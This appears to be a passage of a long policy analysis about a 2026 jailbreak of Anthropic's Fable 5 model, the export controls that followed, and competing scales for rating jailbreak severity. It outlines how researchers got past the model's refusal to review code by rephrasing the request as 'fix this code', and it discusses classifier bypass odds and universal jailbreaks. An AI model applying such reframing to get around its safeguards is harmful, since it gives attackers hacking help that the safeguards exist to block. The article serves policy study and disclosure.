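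By Thursday, June 18, the two sides were reportedly working on a deal. Politico wrote that it would restore access and create a joint framework for deciding when a jailbreak is dangerous. The same day, Chris Cauri, who runs Anthropic's international business, told reporters in Seoul that he was very confident the models would return "in the coming days", but Fable 5 took almost two more weeks to return.

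The delay was partly technical. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already solved the problem and was only refining its changes. The NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, disagreed and asked for more. In its account, Anthropic doesn't mention this rejection and says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have held both views if it thought the safeguards were good in general but wanted this gap closed.

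On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Mythos 5 was less restricted than Fable 5, the public model, but it came back first, presumably because officials could approve a short list of American users more easily than a worldwide audience. Many other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, were still waiting for access at the end of the month.

On June 27, Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA, though several other agencies had agreed that it could return, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). An administration source praised Anthropic for working "positively with the government". The remaining agencies then approved its return, and the government lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

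Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own apps and developer platform on July 1. It promised to bring the model back to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible", so companies that used it through those services, including Amazon's customers, may have been without it for more than 19 days.

### What Amazon and Anthropic said later

Amazon gave several news outlets, including GeekWire on June 15, the same brief statement about governments seeking its advice. It did not confirm that Jassy had spoken to officials. In the passages of his post that the press quoted, Sacks referred only to a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, without naming Amazon. As a result, nearly every detail of what Jassy said, and to whom, comes from unnamed people.

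Amazon stepped back from the negotiations after its first warning, according to Herrera and Nolan, but continued to help with the technical work. Anthropic confirmed on June 30 that Amazon's researchers had written the report, and said it had spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government.

Anthropic described the events again in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters story from October 2, reports that the prospectus attributes the shutdown to the Commerce Department's restrictions and says Anthropic disabled the models for all customers to ensure it complied. The story does not mention Amazon or the disputed refusal. It reports that Anthropic also warned investors that the government could take similar action again, and that this could damage Anthropic's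 reputation with customers and partners whatever the outcome.

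## How serious was the finding, and who gets to judge?

The public evidence suggests that Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 gave attackers little they could not already get from other AI models. However, Anthropic produced most of that evidence, and it covers only the software flaws in Amazon's paper. The government's main worry was that the same technique could have reached the rarer hacking abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5, and the evidence doesn't settle whether it could have.

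In June 2026, the AI industry also had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Amazon, Anthropic, an outside expert chosen by Anthropic, and the US government each formed a view of this one. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with its partners, and Amazon's finding would probably get the lowest rating on it.

### What Amazon's researchers tested

The most detailed public description of the paper comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers asked Fable 5, a Mythos model and an Opus model to review code for security problems. Some of the code was open-source software with flaws already listed in the CVE catalogue, and some was new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but the researchers got past this by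 asking it to fix the code instead. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the fixes work.

The researchers knew where the flaws were, so they could check the models' answers. The planted flaws were especially useful because no model could have encountered them in training. But a test on known flaws cannot show whether a model finds ones that everyone else has missed.

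Moussouris describes the results as scripts that test patches, while Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Both may be describing the same output. Programmers often check a patch by running an attack against the old and new versions of the software and confirming that it fails on the new one. A script that does this also shows how to exploit the vulnerability in the old version.

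Code repair can also serve both defense and attack. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses.

### Anthropic's comparison with other models

Anthropic tested whether less capable models could match what Fable 5 had done in the paper. It named three that found the same vulnerabilities: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It listed eight models that reproduced the paper's single exploit demonstration: the same three, GPT-5.4 and four other Claude models, including the small, inexpensive Haiku 4.5.

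If the comparison is right, an attacker who wanted these particular results did not need Fable 5. Opus 4.8 also answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, so a blocked user might have got the same findings anyway.

Anthropic did not report how many attempts each model needed or whether its testers gave the weaker models hints, such as which file to examine. If Fable 5 found a flaw in nine of ten attempts and a weaker model found it in one of ten, both models could find the flaw, but an attacker searching hundreds of programs would much prefer Fable 5.

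The choice of flaws limits the comparison more seriously. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", and nothing public contradicts that as a description of what the researchers obtained. Showing what they could have obtained would take a different experiment, in which testers collect flaws that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss, then try Amazon's technique on Fable 5 with the same code. If Fable 5 found those flaws too, the bypass would be serious. Anthropic does not describe such a test. Amazon's researchers had a Mythos model available, but Moussouris does not say how its results compared with Fable 5's.

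Anthropic classed the bypass as minor, meaning it reached only into the safety margin or slightly beyond. That rating fits the vulnerability finding, since other models could find the same flaws. It fits the exploit demonstration less well, because Anthropic counts exploit development as high-risk whether or not other models can do it. Anthropic could argue that a script for testing a patch is ordinary defensive work, but the rating would then depend on what the user intends to do with the script, which a classifier cannot determine.

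### Moussouris's review

Moussouris is well qualified to judge a disclosure dispute. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the agency that issued the order against Anthropic.

She went further than Anthropic and denied that there had been a bypass. She argued that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that helping them do so is "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". She thought nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders.

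Her claim that this was no bypass is hard to accept, because Fable 5 refused one request and granted another that revealed much the same information, and Anthropic itself calls the technique a bypass. Her prediction about a fix was half right. Anthropic's new classifier nearly always blocks the technique, but it also hampers harmless coding work, as she had warned.

She also combines the question of whether the bypass was real with the question of whether it justified an export control. A bypass can be real without justifying one, and much of her post concerns the second question. She had spent years renegotiating the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software" in language so broad that it covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. That experience makes her opinion on the side effects of such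 controls valuable, but it has little bearing on how dangerous the Amazon technique was.

### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the Commerce Department to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. By June 15 about 100 people had signed it, according to Kahn. They included academics and staff from Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom, Google and Sophos, a security firm. Some of these employers had a stake in the outcome, since Google hosts Claude and Nvidia was a Glasswing partner.

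The signatories argued that security teams already used other models, including open-source ones, to audit software. They wrote that GPT-5.5, recent Claude models and Kimi could review code much as Fable 5 had for Amazon. They noted that Fable 5's protections were so strict that security professionals had joked about them on launch day.

Moussouris, who signed the letter, says her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's paper, so the letter cannot confirm what the researchers obtained. It is better evidence of what experienced people could already do with other models, which matters for judging how much an attacker gained.

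The letter's signatories had a stronger case about Amazon's technique than about Mythos itself, where they overreached. They wrote that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but Anthropic ranks Mythos 5 above every other model at both. Kahn adds that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability.

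### The administration's view

The administration considered the bypass serious but gave little technical reasoning in public. It described the finding as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. Amazon's credibility is a good reason to believe that the technique worked, which Anthropic accepted anyway, but it does not establish how much harm the technique could do.

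Officials reportedly feared that users could reach Mythos's stronger abilities, and there is a reasonable argument for that fear, although no official is on record making it in these terms. Amazon's researchers needed only a small change of wording, which they found within two days of launch. If the classifiers missed something so simple when the flaws were easy, officials had some reason to doubt them on hard ones. But Moussouris describes a manual process after the first step, which is very different from a model planning and carrying out an attack by itself.

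Some in the government also objected to Anthropic's reviewer. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". The source added that Chris Krebs's support for her analysis also counted against her. President Trump had fired Krebs as head of the government's cybersecurity agency during his first term. The source suggested that the choice of Moussouris might have contributed to the export controls. If so, Anthropic must have shown her the paper before the order arrived, which fits her remark that nobody had expected the order.

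Moussouris's politics have no bearing on whether Haiku 4.5 can reproduce an exploit. But Anthropic alone had picked her, and in mid-June she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. She was easier for officials to dismiss than a reviewer both sides had agreed on would have been.

| Who judged | Had they read the paper? | How they became involved | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
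| Amazon | Its researchers wrote it | Tested the model | Worrying enough for its chief executive to raise with officials |
| Anthropic | Yes | Developed the model | A minor jailbreak |
| Katie Moussouris | Yes | Anthropic asked her | Ordinary defensive work |
| Signatories of the open letter | No, according to Moussouris | Alex Stamos organised the letter | Other models could do similar work |
| US officials | Amazon reportedly shared it with them | Amazon contacted them | Serious enough for export controls, which they lifted on June 30 |

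CAISI came closest to being an independent technical judge, since it tested Fable 5's safeguards itself. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, and the public learned of its favourable opinion of the safeguards through Anthropic.

### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It developed the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so the company that found the June bypass helped write the scale for rating future ones.

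The model for the scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives ordinary software flaws a score from 0 to 10, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains. Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels:

- CJS-0: none, or "Informational"
- CJS-1: low
- CJS-2: medium
- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical

Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant four, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 16 times as serious as a CJS-2, rather than twice.

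An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes. The first two measure what an attacker gets from it, and the other two how soon it could cause harm.

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners, public attack tools or weaker AI models give the same help | The output matches an expert's work, or greatly speeds up experts, and could do severe harm |
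| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so obvious that it might as well be |

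In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) describes a middle level of discoverability for techniques that testers could find with standard effort.

Capability gain depends on how useful the output is to people who know about hacking, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models is needed to get it. A long list of suspected flaws, most of them false alarms, scores lower on capability gain because an expert still has to sort through it. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter weeks to operate, but then produces attacks that impress veteran hackers, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

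The assessment has four steps:

1. The assessor scores capability gain. If the score is zero, the assessment ends and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is.
2. If there is some gain, the assessor scores the other three axes.
3. The four scores are added together, and the total gives a provisional level.
4. The assessor may raise that level but may not lower it.

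Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a level. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. It may exploit a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to patch. Or it may combine with another unfixed finding into something materially worse. Anthropic does not specify who would decide.

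Mitchell reports that Anthropic puts a publicly shared prompt at the top of the scale if it turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. At the bottom is a harmless example, taken from common tutorials, of SQL injection, a well-known way of slipping commands into a website's database.

Small disagreements about capability gain can have large effects on the result. A technique with no gain gets CJS-0 at the first step, even if it is public and works instantly on everything. If an assessor decides the gain is slight rather than zero, the same technique gets high scores on the other three axes and could end up well above the bottom.

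### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, a component many Java programs use to keep logs. The flaw became public in December 2021.

If somebody had jailbroken a capable model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large. A technique that could find only that flaw would have scored zero for breadth, lowering its total. But Anthropic treats a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise a level, so the assessor could have raised it to compensate.

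If somebody jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same result, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The assessment stops there, and the finding is CJS-0. The model behaves the same way in both cases, and only the attacker's alternatives differ.

### Scoring Amazon's finding

The scale did not exist when Amazon made its report. The rating below is an unofficial inference from the draft rules and the public descriptions of the paper.

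If Anthropic's comparison is correct, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the exploit, so the capability gain was zero and the assessment would stop at the first step with a rating of CJS-0.

An assessor who doubted the comparison might give a small score for capability gain, perhaps because Fable 5 found the flaws more reliably. The other axes would then count:

- Breadth would be above zero, because the technique worked on several vulnerabilities. It would probably not be very high, since the researchers used it for one kind of task.
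- Ease of weaponisation is mixed. The request was simple, but the researchers needed several manual steps to make test scripts from the answers.
- Discoverability depends on the date. On June 11 the technique was known to Amazon and the few people it had told, and by June 15 it was in a headline.

The result could then be well above CJS-0, though a critical rating would be hard to justify without evidence of a larger gain.

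Moussouris offered her view that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour as a reason to leave the model alone. Under Anthropic's draft, though, the lack of a near-term fix is a reason to raise a jailbreak's level. An assessor who agreed with everything she wrote could therefore use one part of it to rate the finding CJS-0 and another to argue for a higher level. Anthropic does not say whether an assessor may raise a finding rated CJS-0.

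### When a secret gets out

A secret technique scores low on discoverability, so a leak can raise a jailbreak's severity even if the model and the technique stay the same. In the Amazon case, Moussouris, Anthropic's own reviewer, described the technique publicly while explaining why the finding was not severe. This did little immediate harm because Fable 5 was offline at the time. Had the model still been running, the disclosure would have raised the finding's severity.

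While a jailbreak is still secret, companies must decide how quickly to work and whom to warn, so they need to know how bad it could become. A score that is low only as long as everyone who knows about the jailbreak keeps it secret is a poor guide to that, especially for Fable 5, where three cloud hosts and the government may all have to know.

Anthropic could fix this by publishing two scores. The first would combine capability gain and breadth, and would not change if the vulnerability became public. The second would combine ease of weaponisation and discoverability, and assessors would update it as circumstances changed. Anthropic already describes the axes in these two pairs, so the change would be small.

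### A baseline that keeps moving

Capability gain also changes as other tools improve, and this can happen quickly. By September, a new Chinese model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, could build complete software exploits without human help, according to Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Five months earlier, Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to do this with sophisticated exploits.

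GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Its safeguards were also weak. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had reason to emphasise the contrast. But a CAISI assessment published on September 17 had ranked GLM-5.3 highest among open-weight models for cyber ability.

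In June, Moussouris predicted that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos within months. GLM-5.3 partly supports her prediction, although Fasano and colleagues compare it with the April version of Mythos rather than with Mythos 5.

Under the draft scale, a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to write a certain kind of exploit might have scored high in June and low in October, because by then GLM-5.3 could write the same exploit for anyone. The score is a fair measure of how much danger the jailbreak adds, but it doesn't measure the total danger, which has gone up. One developer's weak safeguards can therefore lower the official severity of jailbreaks in other developers' models.

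The moving baseline also rewards delay. A developer that took three months to assess a report could compare the jailbreak with models released in the meantime, and might rate it lower than a developer that assessed it on the first day would. Each rating should therefore include a date, ideally the day the finder sent the report, and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison.

### The developer as its own judge

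A developer is usually the first to assess a report about its own model and has reasons to prefer a low rating, although Anthropic has not said that only developers may use its scale. In its June 30 account, Anthropic placed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then in the minor category, without listing them.

An outsider might want to check at least one case. CNAS reports, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with the model within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic may have been referring only to reports made after the launch, or the institute's jailbreak may have unlocked little of value. The public descriptions are too brief to tell which is true.

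Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many leading developers before release, complains about this arrangement in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. He and his co-authors write that developers listen to vulnerability reports but dispute their severity. Developers also decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI has good personal contacts at these companies, so a finder without them can probably expect no better.

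Resilient Cyber makes a similar criticism of the scale itself, arguing that developers who own the rules for rating their models will face doubts about their credibility. Its author has a stake in the criticism, having helped found a rival scoring project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), and recommends it as the obvious place to do the work. The criticism is still sound, because in the Amazon case the whole rating depends on capability gain, and Anthropic ran the tests that support a score of zero.

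Outsiders could repeat those tests fairly cheaply because GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and the Claude models were all available to customers. They would need the code from Amazon's paper, the exact requests and the number of attempts. Once the new classifier was in place, Anthropic and Amazon could have given these to several reviewers with little risk, particularly as Anthropic says the results were harmless.

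### Severity depends on what the model can touch

Resilient Cyber also objects that the scale does not account for how a company uses the model. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. A developer cannot know every customer's setup, so each enterprise customer would have to adjust the score for its own. Resilient Cyber expects most will not, because few did so with CVSS.

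CVSS has a mixed record as a guide to action. For years US agencies used its scores to set repair deadlines, according to Resilient Cyber. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has now replaced that policy with a method that produces a decision rather than a score. A basic CVSS score leaves out whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet.

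Anthropic's draft has a similar gap. Its axes measure how easily someone could misuse a jailbreak, but not whether anyone has. Anthropic's June outline of the scale did mention active attacks on power grids or banks as part of an example of the most severe class. But on Amazon's cloud, Anthropic might have to ask Amazon about attacks before it could rate a jailbreak properly.

### CNAS's four axes

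CNAS published its own proposal on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. It would have CAISI and the National Security Agency assess severity, as part of a standing government process for handling jailbreaks. They would consider four things:

- **Universality:** whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields.
- **Depth:** whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
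- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting content is, from material already available elsewhere to severe harm otherwise out of reach.
- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

Three of these resemble Anthropic's axes, but depth has no direct equivalent in the draft scale and is a useful addition. The UK institute took hours to break Fable 5 in single exchanges and days to extend the method to agentic tasks. The second result is more worrying because an agent can carry out many steps of an attack. The public accounts of Amazon's technique suggest it had little depth, since the researchers did much of the work between steps themselves.

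CNAS does not assign numbers to the four judgements or explain how to combine them, so two officials could agree on all four and still disagree about whether a jailbreak was severe. But its approach covers biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking, whereas Anthropic wrote the CJS scale only for cyber jailbreaks.

### 0DIN's formula

0DIN, which pays bounties for jailbreaks, uses a more mechanical method. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* calculates a score from 0 to 10 out of four measurements, each a fraction between 0 and 1:

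- the share of tested developers whose models the jailbreak affects (weight 0.25)
- the share of tested models that it affects (weight 0.15)
- "retargetability", the share of tested subjects on which it works (weight 0.3)
- "fidelity", the average quality of the answers (weight 0.3)

0DIN multiplies each measurement by its weight, adds up the results and multiplies the total by ten.

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five developers, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, and its answers average 80% for quality. The calculation is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), which gives 6.95.

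0DIN's method leaves less room for argument than Anthropic's, because anyone with the same test results would get the same score. It also gives a technique that works on all five developers' models two points more than one that works on only one developer's, before counting the extra models. Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, the score can fall to zero if other models give the same help.

0DIN rates how widely a technique defeats safeguards, while Anthropic rates what an attacker gains compared with the alternatives. Breadth would matter for a jailbreak like Skeleton Key, which worked on models from six developers in 2024. A jailbreak that worked on every leading model would score high with 0DIN. An assessor using Anthropic's draft would first have to decide whether a rival's jailbroken model counts as an "existing tool". If it does, each developer could cite the others' models and rate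 the same serious jailbreak as harmless.

0DIN's formula would be little use for judging the Amazon finding. Its five standard tests cover methamphetamine, fentanyl, nerve agents, anthrax and copying a passage from Harry Potter, and none involves hacking. 0DIN also sets retargetability to zero when a technique cannot be adapted to other subjects, so even a severe jailbreak that worked only for cyberattacks could score no more than 7.

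| What is being measured | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the output | Capability gain | Unlocks | Fidelity |
| Range of forbidden behaviour | Breadth | Universality | Retargetability |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis | Not scored |
| Availability of the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion | Not scored |
| Use in long, agentic tasks | Not scored | Depth | Not scored |
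| Number of developers affected | Not scored | No separate axis | Shares of developers and models affected |

### Who should own the scale

Ferreira (2026) reported on November 10, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. OpenAI and Meta belong to the Forum but were not among the Glasswing partners that Anthropic named in the summer, so the proposal could give rival developers a common vocabulary.

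The Forum is still an association of the companies whose models it would rate. AIVSS, the project that Resilient Cyber favours, belongs to OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks. The project's founding members include people from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Google and Microsoft, but also from CISA, the National Security Agency and the US standards institute, NIST. AIVSS covers a much wider range of AI vulnerabilities than jailbreaks, and was at version 0.8 in the summer of 2026.

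An independent owner of the rules could stop a developer from writing them in its own favour, but someone would still have to apply them. An assessor scoring the capability gain from a jailbreak of Fable 5 needs the finder's full report, the weaker models for comparison and, ideally, a Mythos model to show what the safeguards were blocking. Few organisations outside Anthropic, its partners and the government have all three.

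## Who decides whether to patch, restrict or withdraw the model?

Only the developer can repair a model's safeguards, but others can cut off access to it. A cloud host can stop offering the model, an enterprise customer can stop using it, and in June 2026 the US government in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide. Finding a vulnerability gives a partner no say in the response. Amazon could have acted against Fable 5 in June only because it also hosted the model.

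### Who can carry out each response

CNAS lists possible responses ranging from patching one jailbreak to cutting off public access, with identity checks and broader corrections to the safeguards in between.

The mildest option is usually a new classifier that blocks the technique. The developer can also widen the safety margin of an existing classifier, or retrain the model, which generally takes longer but may stop related techniques too. Identity checks let a developer keep a risky ability available to people it trusts. Where those checks are weak, the model refuses more requests from everyone. Anthropic expects to block high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting that work to "known good actors".

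| Response | Developer | Cloud host | Enterprise customer | US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | Trains it and puts it into service | Can add its own filters, and can delay an update to copies it runs | Can add filters to its own application | Can ask for one and test it |
| Retraining | The only party that can do it | Can stop offering the old version | Can switch to another model | Can ask for it |
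| Identity checks | Can require them | Can check its account holders | Can check its own staff | Can make access depend on nationality |
| Limited access | Chooses who gets the model | Can admit fewer customers than the developer allows | Can limit which staff use it | Can approve or reject names on the list |
| Removal from one cloud | Can request it, or do it directly where it runs the model | Can do it alone | Can move to another cloud | Can force it through an order to the developer |
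| Full withdrawal | Can do it, with the hosts' help | Can act only on its own cloud | Can act only for itself | Can force it, and can block the model's return |

Amazon could have removed Fable 5 from Bedrock as soon as its researchers got past the safeguards. It apparently kept offering the model, even though its chief executive was worried enough to call the Treasury secretary, because Anthropic had to ask AWS to cut off access after the government's order. Amazon has not publicly explained why it didn't act sooner. It may have thought the danger too small to justify disrupting its customers, or seen little point in acting alone while the model remained available elsewhere.

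All these powers depend on the developer or its hosts running the model. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can practically contain its spread.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

A partner that controls its own service may also be able to release a model before the developer thinks it is ready. Microsoft and OpenAI tried to prevent this with a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures date from 2021. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one would go to the board for review before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft said the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

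Microsoft nevertheless tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance, according to a *New Yorker* investigation summarised by Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, a director on OpenAI's own board, heard about it informally after a board meeting where the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

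After the *New Yorker* article appeared, Microsoft acknowledged that the Indian tests had involved GPT-4. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw had earlier told *The New York Times* that they had not. The claims about the missing clearance and OpenAI's advice still rest on the magazine's reporting.

Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* dates the test to the end of 2022, a few months before the new Bing launched in the West. When journalists asked about it in 2023, Microsoft told Semafor only that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models".

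Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 could still be true, because the review may have come after the Indian test began. But if the *New Yorker* is right, the board's authority to review a model did not let it stop a partner that already had the model and a service to run it on. OpenAI's directors had little chance to object in time, because nobody had told them about the release.

### The dispute over Fable 5

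In June 2026 the administration and Anthropic disagreed about what Amazon's report required Anthropic to do.

The administration reasoned roughly that a credible partner had shown users could get past Fable 5's safeguards, which were all that kept the public from Mythos 5's hacking abilities. In its view, only Anthropic could fix the flaw, so the company had to do so or take the model offline until it had. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

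Officials also objected to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said Anthropic's staff were "overly confident". Several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* say the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of the president's June 2 executive order on AI. An official also claimed Anthropic had said Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

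Before the launch, testers, including the US and British governments, spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, and Anthropic doubled the number of people working on those safeguards in the final month. This is good evidence that Anthropic took the risk seriously before June 9, but it does not show how the company responded on June 12.

Fox Business also reports that five companies besides Amazon found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. That would greatly strengthen the administration's case. But Fox Business neither names the companies nor describes what they did, and Anthropic understood that the government had received only one jailbreak.

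Anthropic replied that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would have to recall every advanced model, because every safeguard now in use is vulnerable to such jailbreaks. It said that applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

That argument is effective against a rule that a model must have no jailbreaks, which press reports in June suggested some officials wanted. It is less effective against the rule Sacks described, which would let the developer fix the reported problem instead of withdrawing the model. The government eventually let Fable 5 return even though Anthropic still expected people to find more jailbreaks.

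Even the milder rule could keep a model offline much of the time. If finders reported one narrow jailbreak a month and the model had to stay offline during each 19-day repair, it would be unavailable almost two-thirds of the time. A developer could avoid most of that downtime by keeping the model running while it worked on less serious findings.

The administration also never meant to apply its rule to everyone. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This may explain why the administration issued no export order for GPT-5.5 after the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for it in April. A bypass matters more when the model can do more damage. By that reasoning, though, officials would have needed to show that Amazon's technique gave access to the abilities that set Mythos apart, and they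 published no evidence that it did.

Katie Moussouris, the outside expert Anthropic consulted, rejected the choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it, because she thought any fix would make the model worse at defence.

### What the new classifier fixed, and what it cost

Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, so Moussouris was wrong if she meant that nobody could block it, but she was closer to the truth about the underlying behaviour. Anthropic lists debugging and "fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities in code" among the benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers are not supposed to block. Some of Amazon's test code contained flaws already in the public CVE catalogue, so asking the model to fix it closely fits that description. The technique therefore began with a request Anthropic normally wants to allow, and the classifier trained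 to stop it now flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

Anthropic has not said how many more. A small error rate can affect many harmless users, because they far outnumber attackers. Suppose programmers send a million harmless requests a day and attackers send 100 that use Amazon's technique. A classifier that catches 99% of the attacks stops 99 of them. If it also flags one in 200 harmless requests, it interrupts 5,000 of them a day, about 50 for every attack it stops.

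After an interruption, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a programmer gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained of restrictions on coding and on basic biology questions. The new classifier probably didn't cause the biology complaints, since Anthropic aimed it at cybersecurity.

The 99% figure should also be read with care, because an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 69 attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might notice someone who kept trying.

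The new classifier's benefit is harder to establish than its drawbacks. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 matched Fable 5's results from Amazon's paper, so the classifier protects people only if the same technique would also have led Fable 5 to flaws that weaker models miss. If Anthropic was right that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, the classifier made defenders' work harder and achieved little beyond gaining the government's approval.

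The change may also have covered more than Amazon's technique. In its main account, Anthropic describes one improved classifier aimed at the behaviour in the report. On X, it described "a new set of classifiers to target and block more cybersecurity tasks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

### What CAISI's assessment adds

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, thought highly of both the old and the new safeguards, according to Anthropic. Its opinion of the old ones suggests that Fable 5 was not carelessly protected when it went on sale, though CAISI reportedly asked for more changes before the model returned.

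A Commerce Department official later made CAISI's role in the decision more puzzling. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls. In July, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns before the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he replied, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments.

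If CAISI's work led to the order, its high opinion of the safeguards then in place is odd. CAISI may have been more worried about the model's hacking ability, or may have tested the safeguards only during the later talks. It is unclear from Kessler's answer, as S&P Global reports it, when CAISI made its assessment. The order came a day after Amazon's chief executive spoke to the Treasury secretary, so any new evaluation of Amazon's technique must have been quick.

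### Why an export order shut the model down for everyone

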